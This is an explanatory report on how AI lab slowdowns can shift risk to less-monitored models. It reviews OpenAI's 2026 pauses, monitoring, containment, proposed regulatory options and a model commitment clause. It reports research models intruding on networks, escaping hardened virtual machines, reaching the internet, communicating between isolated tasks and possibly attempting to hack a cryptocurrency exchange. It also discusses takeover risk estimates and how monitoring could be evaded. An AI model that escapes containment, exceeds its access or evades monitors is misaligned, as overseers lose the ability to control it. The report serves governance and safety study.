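The incident partially tests the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August. In July, the company took 11 days to notice an intrusion by a research model that it wasn't monitoring. In September, it detected a problem with a research model in 15 minutes. The second incident was much simpler, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the monitoring clearly covered at least one model that was not on sale. OpenAI had more trouble stopping the model. Under the August procedure, staff should have paused the work within 30 minutes of a serious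 alert unless they could show it was a false alarm, but this run lasted about five times that long.

The September incident followed the first pause but was not necessarily caused by it. OpenAI attributed the incident to a gap in its network controls, and the company had restarted its large RL run more than three weeks earlier. Pressure to make up for lost time could have led OpenAI to restart too soon, but no published evidence supports this. The incident may have been part of a larger problem. According to Kahn, the research company Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20.

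This pause left more room for displacement than the others in 2026. It applied only to the most capable models, so researchers who needed a model with tools would have had to wait or use a weaker one. Some probably switched, which would satisfy the first part of the claim. Monitoring would have covered any model at Sol's level or above in RL and in evaluations with tools, so the second part more likely holds for weaker models, or for everyday work outside those settings. The size of the added risk is unknown.

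The pause did not stop releases from lower tiers, since OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol while it was still in effect.

### Changes after the second pause

According to OpenAI, the pause ended on October 1. Three weeks later, its *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had used its strongest models to attack its new containment system. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI therefore used at least some of its computing power to find weaknesses in the environments where it trains models.

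*OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's frontier models now train on a stored copy of the web. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. OpenAI can also cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese summary of OpenAI's November account.

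These changes address the failure to stop the September run. The 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order, so the automatic stop matters more when staff are slow to decide. A ban on internet access for frontier training does less for smaller runs, some of which might still have a live connection. The August rule would require monitoring of those runs if the model was as capable as Sol and using tools.

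On November 16, OpenAI announced that four outside organizations would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). These organizations could check whether the monitoring covers all the models it should, but only if their agreements with OpenAI let them examine models other than the flagship.

### The figures needed to measure displacement

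Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how it divided its computing among its models before, during and after a pause. OpenAI's 85 percent figure is the closest available, but it covers one week and only the RL work the company analyzed. A full record would also show how much computing went to models below Sol's level.

Staffing figures are just as limited. OpenAI has not published how many people changed projects during its pauses, or what they worked on. Anthropic's figure of 150 covers only product engineers and comes from the spring. Neither company has published how much its employees use each model, which would show whether they switched to weaker models when they couldn't use the strongest ones.

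To detect displacement, a researcher would need each model's share of total computing and the trend in that share before the pause. Total computing for each model would not be enough, because the labs are expanding so quickly. OpenAI's fleet grew about four and a half times in 2025, or 6 percent every two weeks. A smaller model could therefore have used 6 percent more computing during a two-week pause without taking any work from the flagship.

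## How to write a slowdown that covers a model family

A commitment to slow down has to specify what it covers. It can cover one named model, a model family, every model above some level of ability, how the company divides its computing power, or the total risk from everything the company runs. This choice largely determines how much work the company can move outside the commitment.

### Five things a commitment can cover

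| Commitment covers | Trigger | What it catches | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named model | A problem with that model | Work on that model only | Continue the work on a sibling or a successor with a new name |
| A model family | A problem in any member | Fine-tuned, distilled and compressed versions, including in-house ones | Train a model from a separate base |
| Models above a capability level | A test score at or above the level | Any sufficiently capable model, whatever its ancestry | Stay just below the level, or run tests that understate ability |
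| Shares of computing | A start date, after which the limits always apply | Training and experiments on models of every size | Relabel research as customer service or safety work |
| Total assessed risk | An outside estimate above a cap | Every model and use that the assessors know about | Withhold information from the assessors, or put pressure on them |

A slowdown that names one model disrupts the company least, because it delays only one product. Outsiders can see whether the company has released the model, but not whether it has stopped training it. Anthropic's summer pause lasted several weeks before the public heard of it.

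Covering a model family makes sense when models can inherit the problem, as derivatives of OpenAI's July research model might have. The burden grows with the family, because the commitment also covers old and harmless versions. Checking compliance requires a reliable record of which models were derived from which.

Defining a slowdown by capability level works better when the danger is a skill, such as hacking, that unrelated models can share. OpenAI's rule for monitoring models at Sol's level or above takes this approach. A capability level also requires the company to test all its models repeatedly, and outsiders need access to in-house models to confirm the scores.

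A limit on the share of its computing that a lab may use to improve models is easy to express as a number, and auditors can check it against the lab's records of what its chips were doing. But it slows harmless research along with dangerous research, and it doesn't control which models the lab works on. A lab limited to 5 percent could use that entire share on the model it tests least.

A cap on total risk comes closest to what the displacement ratio measures, because it would count a rise in risk from a research model against a fall in risk from the flagship. It is also the hardest to administer, since it requires skilled assessors with extensive access to the company, and two competent assessors could reach very different estimates.

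### The AI Futures Project's four options

The most detailed public proposals come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes scenarios of how AI might develop. Its August 2026 paper, *How to pace the US frontier*, sets out four options for the American government. Three of them restrict computing, the use of models or total risk, so they apply well beyond a company's flagship. The simplest is a complete pause.

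#### A pause that includes internal models

The government would temporarily forbid companies from making frontier models more capable, including models they use only in-house. It could enforce this by requiring companies to use their chips only to serve outside customers and to leave any spare chips idle.

The pause would block most of the ways risk could move to other models, because a company couldn't use the freed chips to train a smaller model. But companies could generate training data before the pause and use it afterward, and their engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. The pause would also stop safety research that needs computing, unless the government made an exception, which companies might exploit. The project therefore treats the pause as a stopgap until the government can adopt a more flexible rule.

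#### Minimum shares for customers and safety

A longer-lasting rule might require a company to use at least 70 percent of its computing to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable, including training, experiments and the AI agents that help with research.

A company could evade the customer minimum by having an outside firm generate training data with the company's models and then buying that data. It could also train on records of its customers' use. The project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data during the slowdown.

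The safety minimum is harder to enforce, because a regulator may not be able to tell safety research from capabilities research. The project's solution is to make companies publish the code and results. A company that used its safety allocation to improve its models would then pay the whole cost of the research and share the benefits with its competitors.

The project acknowledges that, to avoid publishing its most advanced code, a company might keep that code out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant to its best models. It suggests starting with a minimum of about 5 percent, letting auditors approve some redactions, and raising the minimum to 25 percent once the system works.

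The project modeled these minimum shares starting when AI can fully automate software engineering. It assumed that published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of computing would, for an effective total of 10 percent. It concluded that fixed shares would provide most of their extra time while AI was still relatively weak. This is a serious drawback because the project thinks extra time is most valuable later, when the systems are more dangerous and can contribute more to safety research.

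OpenAI used about half its computing for R&D in 2025. If nearly all of that went to capabilities, a reduction to an effective 10 percent would be a roughly fivefold cut. Under Tadepalli's formula for research progress, a fivefold cut in experimental computing would slow discovery to about 49 percent of its old pace if effective labor stayed the same. But AI agents need computing too, and if effective labor also fell fivefold, the pace would drop to 20 percent. The more a lab relies on agents, the closer it would come to the lower figure.

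#### A minimum age for models used in research

Instead of setting minimum shares, the government could let companies use only older models for AI research. The project suggests models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers would then normally get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it, which would reverse the usual order and give the public more time to adapt.

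An age limit is unusually hard to evade by switching to a smaller model, because a small model that finished training last week is as ineligible as a new flagship. It would also delay the point at which an AI system doing research could sabotage that research or shape its successor to share its goals. In the project's model, progress under an age limit is faster than under the minimum shares at low capability levels and slower at high ones.

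The rule has to specify which changes restart the nine months. A company could keep improving an old model indefinitely if no update restarted the period. But if every update did, a company that repaired a safety problem in an older model would lose the use of that model for research, so it might put off repairs, as the owners of old power plants did. Auditors would also have to decide which uses count as AI research. The project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety work, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too easy to exploit.

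#### A cap on assessed risk

The project's preferred option, if the government can carry it out well, is to limit the risk itself. Several outside organizations would get employee-level access to each company and estimate the chance that its work over a coming period would lead to catastrophe. The government would combine their estimates into a weighted average and require the company to keep that average below a maximum.

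The project illustrates this with a risk limit of about 1 percent a month for each company. In its example, moving from automated coding to AI that outperforms top human experts takes a year and a half at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes control. Regulation lowers that chance to about 40 percent. This is consistent with the monthly limit, since if three companies each run an independent 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42 percent.

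Under a monthly limit, total risk grows as the transition gets longer. By the same calculation, if the slowdown stretched the transition to three years and every company stayed exactly at its limit, the total would rise to about 66 percent. A monthly limit therefore needs a limit on cumulative risk as well, or has to tighten when development takes longer.

The project calls its number enormously high and contrasts it with the American aviation standard of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It still expects companies would struggle to meet the project's number during very rapid progress. They would need plans for a training run that produced a more capable model than expected, and managers the assessors trusted to follow those plans.

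A risk cap would reward choices that a general slowdown wouldn't. A company could stay within its limit by choosing a less efficient but safer design, or by withdrawing one misaligned model while continuing other work. But companies would press assessors for lower estimates, and a hostile government could use subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked. The cap might also give companies too little reason to fund long-term safety research, since it may not reduce next month's risk.

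#### Timing and legal authority

The project's members are confident that aggressive pacing would be worthwhile once AI can automate software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to start now, but all support a moderate trial. They estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, which limits how long the United States could act alone.

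The AI Futures Project believes the government could require pacing with almost no preparation. A commenter on its post objected that no existing law mentions computing shares, frontier training runs or capability caps. The government would probably have to rely on emergency economic powers or the Defense Production Act, and nobody has used either to slow a technology. A company can adopt similar limits voluntarily without waiting for Congress.

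### Deciding when to slow down

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), published well before the 2026 pauses, Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed a coordinated slowdown based on tests for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some research and development and notify other developers, who would pause similar work. The developers would resume once they had adequate safety measures. Participation could be voluntary, agreed by contract, or required by a common auditor or by law. Because the scheme pauses kinds of work, it could also cover a company's other models, but only if the list of paused activities includes work on them.

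In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the American government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for moderating the speed of automated AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter and that the signatories included Amodei and Pachocki. By one count, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's, and 1.9 percent of Google's.

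The signatories asked for the means to slow development. They did not call for a slowdown at that time or specify which models one should cover. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, criticized the letter for understating the danger. He doubted that security measures or better oversight would help much once AI systems could rapidly improve themselves.

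IFP, an American think tank, defines pacing as a conditional rule. The government would identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would push its computing and staff toward customers and new applications, or toward safety research and protecting society. The rule addresses displacement directly because it specifies where the freed resources would go.

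In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), Pachocki argues that companies should turn voluntary policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development." Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. Until such standards exist, Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, but does not specify a capability level or test result that would trigger a slowdown.

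OpenAI's guidelines for frontier RL training, published on September 28, are more concrete about the decision to continue a run. Their ideal is a safety case, the kind of argument that safety-critical industries have traditionally used to justify deploying a system (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). OpenAI applies the idea earlier, during training, but acknowledges that its arguments can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

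The argument has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Another member of staff then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws and independently estimates the risk. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese summary of the guidelines. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

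A safety case for one run can also protect other models. Under the guidelines, a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, should trigger a plan to pause all affected training jobs. If the flagship and a small model run in the same flawed environment, both should stop. But the small model would need its own safety case only if OpenAI counted its run as frontier training.

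On November 30, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a more general trigger. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. One measure of progress would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass the first check, which concerns how well people can monitor a model. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, regards the plan as a fancy way of proposing no limits.

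Perplexity is most useful for comparing base models after pretraining, which is a weakness in a trigger meant to cover a whole model family. Reinforcement learning can make a smaller model much more capable without making it better at predicting text, so a company could build a dangerous derivative without crossing a perplexity threshold. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests, which would have to detect such derivatives.

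### A model clause

A workable commitment could combine a model family, a capability level and a limit on moving computing:

1. While the slowdown lasts, the company will not make a covered model more capable or extend its use to new people or tasks, inside or outside the company.
2. The slowed model and its family are covered. The family includes every model with the same base, and every model trained on a family member's outputs or grades. Any other model is covered if it reaches the agreed danger level on the tests that led to the slowdown.
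3. A model's name and size make no difference, and neither does whether the company sells it.
4. A family member other than the slowed model is exempt if full tests put it clearly below the danger level and find no sign of the problem that prompted the slowdown. The exemption lasts 90 days. It ends sooner if all changes since the last full test have together raised the model's score by an agreed amount.
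5. No other model may receive a larger share of the company's computing for training and experiments than it averaged over the eight weeks before the slowdown, unless it gets the same tests and monitoring as the slowed model. Freed computing may serve existing products, support safety work or remain idle.
6. Safety tests, repairs and safety research on covered models may continue in secured environments, provided that outside assessors can inspect the records.

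The family rule in paragraph 2 addresses inherited behavior, and the danger level covers equally capable models from other families. A model trained on another model's grades counts as part of its family, because a misaligned grader could reward the wrong behavior without writing any of the training data. A company would need to interpret this sensibly, since a strong flagship may have graded something in the training of nearly every recent model. The exemption in paragraph 4 keeps the broad definition from halting all those models.

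Paragraph 4 counts changes from the last full test because a company could otherwise divide a large improvement into many small ones. If the agreed limit is five points and each update adds three, no single update exceeds the limit, but the second brings the total to six and ends the exemption. The full tests should include fine-tuning intended to bring out the dangerous ability, since a model's ordinary score may understate it.

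The limit in paragraph 5 is set as a share of a company's total computing because AI companies' totals grow quickly. A share works for a pause of a few weeks. But at the rate OpenAI's fleet grew in 2025, a model with a constant share would receive about twice as much computing after six months, so a long slowdown would also need a limit on the absolute amount.

### Applying the clause to a lab with four models

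A hypothetical lab halts its flagship model because of the model's hacking ability. The lab has 100 units of computing, 38 of which serve customers. The danger level on its hacking test is 50, and the lab defines "clearly below" that level as less than 40.

| Model | Origin | Hacking score | Computing before the slowdown | Effect of the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | Its own base | 70 | 30 | Capability training stops |
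| Research model | A separate base | 62 | 20 | Capability training stops because of its score |
| Small coding model | Distilled from the flagship | 35 | 10 | Continues at its old share while exempt |
| Small transcription model | Unrelated to the others | 5 | 2 | Continues at its old share |

The slowdown would still cover the lab's research model if the lab renamed it and sold it as a coding assistant. Work on the lab's separate coding model could continue until two three-point updates raised its score to 41. The model would then lose its exemption, and it would stay covered if a new full test confirmed the score.

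The effect on risk depends on where the freed computing goes. The next table uses the remaining risks per unit of computing from the earlier worked example: 2 on the flagship, 4 on the research model, 1 on a small model and 0.2 for serving customers. The risk for safety research is set at 1. In the first two rows, the lab moves most of the freed computing to models the commitment doesn't cover.

| Commitment covers | Computing freed | Where it goes | Risk removed | Risk added | D |
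|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flagship | 30 | 15 to the research model, 10 to the coding model, 5 to customers | 60 | 71 | 1.18 |
| The flagship's family, with no exemptions | 40 | 35 to the research model, 5 to customers | 70 | 141 | 2.01 |
| Everything in the model clause | 50 | 40 to customers, 10 to safety research | 140 | 18 | 0.13 |

A slowdown that covers only the model family produces the worst result, because it halts the fairly harmless coding model and leaves the research model as the main place for the freed computing power to go. Broader coverage can therefore increase displacement if it still omits the most dangerous alternative.

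The lab wouldn't necessarily have to halt its research model to avoid this. If it scrutinized that model as closely as the flagship, the model's remaining risk would fall from 4 to 1.6 per unit, and D would be about 0.58 even if the slowdown covered only the flagship. A real company's estimates of these risks would be far less certain, but the order in which to address them would often be clear. The company should look first at its most capable model outside the commitment, then at how closely it monitors that model.

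### Checking that a company complies

The simplest evidence would be a register of every model a company trains, listing each model's parents, training data, graders, latest full test and current uses. A digital fingerprint of the weights would identify a model even if its name changed. Because any further training changes the fingerprint, the register would also need to link each new version to the one before it.

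OpenAI's September guidelines include part of this. Under them, companies should be able to identify everything they have used a misaligned model for, such as generating data or grading other models (IT之家, *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则*, 2026). A complete register would have helped in July, when OpenAI took several days to find a related version of its research model that was still in use.

As well as choosing entries from the register and checking that those models exist, inspectors should choose running jobs at random and check whether the models in them appear in the register. The first check alone would never reveal a model missing from the register.

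#### Computing records

Logs of computing use can reveal work that a company has left out. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, which provide 33.6 million chip-hours over two weeks. If the recorded jobs and idle time add up to only 31 million, the missing 2.6 million are enough to run more than 7,700 chips for the full two weeks. Bills from cloud providers are an independent check on the total.

Logs are less useful for determining a job's purpose. A researcher could label an experiment "safety" even if its main result was a better product, so auditors would need to read some of the code and talk to the people running the experiment. OpenAI's guidelines also call for records of agents' actions that nobody can secretly alter, which would help investigators reconstruct what a model did. In November, the company introduced Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* page describes as a new way to "track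 and stop AI workloads." If it covers smaller models, such a system could supply much of the evidence for the computing limit in the model clause.

#### Disclosures about in-house models

Regulators and the public also need regular information about models that never go on sale. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes disclosures about the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of such models. It defines an internally deployed model by the work it does, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. The definition includes models that customers can also use, which definitions based on exclusive internal access would miss.

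Several of the proposed disclosures would help detect whether a slowdown has moved risk to less-examined models. A company would say whether its in-house models are fine-tuned or distilled versions of public ones. It would report how long the in-house models usually work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. It would also report the share of its internal inference that goes to these models, averaged over the month before publication.

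That last figure would need more detail to show displacement during a short pause. If a company published it every three months, a two-week pause early in the quarter would fall outside the final month's average. A combined figure for all in-house models would also hide a shift from the flagship to a research model. Weekly figures for each model would fix both problems, though a company could reasonably give these only to regulators or auditors.

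Charnock and colleagues recognize that disclosure can do harm. Details about a company's computing could reveal its plans and lead competitors to speed up. Information about safeguards could help attackers, or a misaligned model, evade them. They suggest publishing summaries and sharing the sensitive details in confidence. For benchmark results, they propose a report after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

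#### Whistleblowers

Employees may know that a "safety" job is improving a product, or that a team has moved to a model missing from the register. The AI Futures Project suggests that interviews with employees and strong legal protection for them might be enough to verify how a company divides its computing, if the penalties for cheating were severe. IFP also recommends federal protection for whistleblowers in its plan for automated AI research. Whistleblowing works best when many people know about a violation, so it is a weaker safeguard against a small project whose staff don't know how their work relates to the company's commitment.

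#### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors can compare all these kinds of evidence if they have enough access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. METR could use this access to finish checking how Anthropic divides its computing power, if the company allowed it.

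An assessor can find faults that a company has missed. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors are more limited. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine human control during training, tests and internal deployment, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week review of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after pretraining. Neither team's announced goals include tracking how computing power moves between models.

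Altman promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet this promise. Many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). But the agreement lets Apollo Research publicly explain the limits of its work, so if OpenAI kept the team away from smaller or experimental models, readers could at least learn that the assessment hadn't covered them.

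### Would broad coverage stop safety research?

The strongest practical objection to covering so many models is that researchers need them to make AI safer. They can't test a fix without running the model, and the most relevant experiments may need the model the company has restricted. A pause that banned all work on a family could leave its safety problems unsolved.

The exception in paragraph 6 allows this work but creates the labeling problem that the AI Futures Project tries to solve through publication. Pachocki's examples show how closely the two kinds of research can overlap. Training models on human preferences was an alignment method that also made early AI assistants useful, and progress in reasoning made it possible to monitor models' written reasoning. A strict ban would lose some such advances, but a generous exception would let companies continue some of the research they had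 promised to slow.

A company could decide uncertain cases by how much danger each project creates. An experiment that measures whether an existing model tries to escape can proceed in a secure environment, even if the results later help the company build better models. But the company should delay a large training run that is likely to produce a more capable model, even if staff expect to learn something about safety from it. Assessors would sometimes disagree about how to classify a project, but they wouldn't need to decide whether every experiment was purely safety research.

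Concern about harmless models is easier to address, because most of them need only a quick check. Suppose a company has 90 models, a full test takes 200 staff hours and a screening test takes two. Fully testing every model would take 18,000 hours. If screening cleared 80 of them, the company would need 180 hours for screening and 2,000 for full tests of the other ten. It could also fully test five of the cleared models, chosen at random, to check the screening, which would bring the total to 3,180 hours. The screening would have to measure the specific danger that prompted the slowdown rather than general ability.

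Some useful small models would still arrive later, and a company that accepted broad coverage could lose business to one that didn't. IFP's criteria for good policy include avoiding rules that systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. A voluntary commitment can't fully meet this criterion, because competitors are free to ignore it. Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training, which shows that a company may abandon a demanding commitment when its rivals haven't made the same one.

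A company that can't adopt the whole clause could start with the register and the limit on moving computing power to less-monitored models. These would not affect most of its ordinary work, and any stricter commitment it made later would depend on the register.
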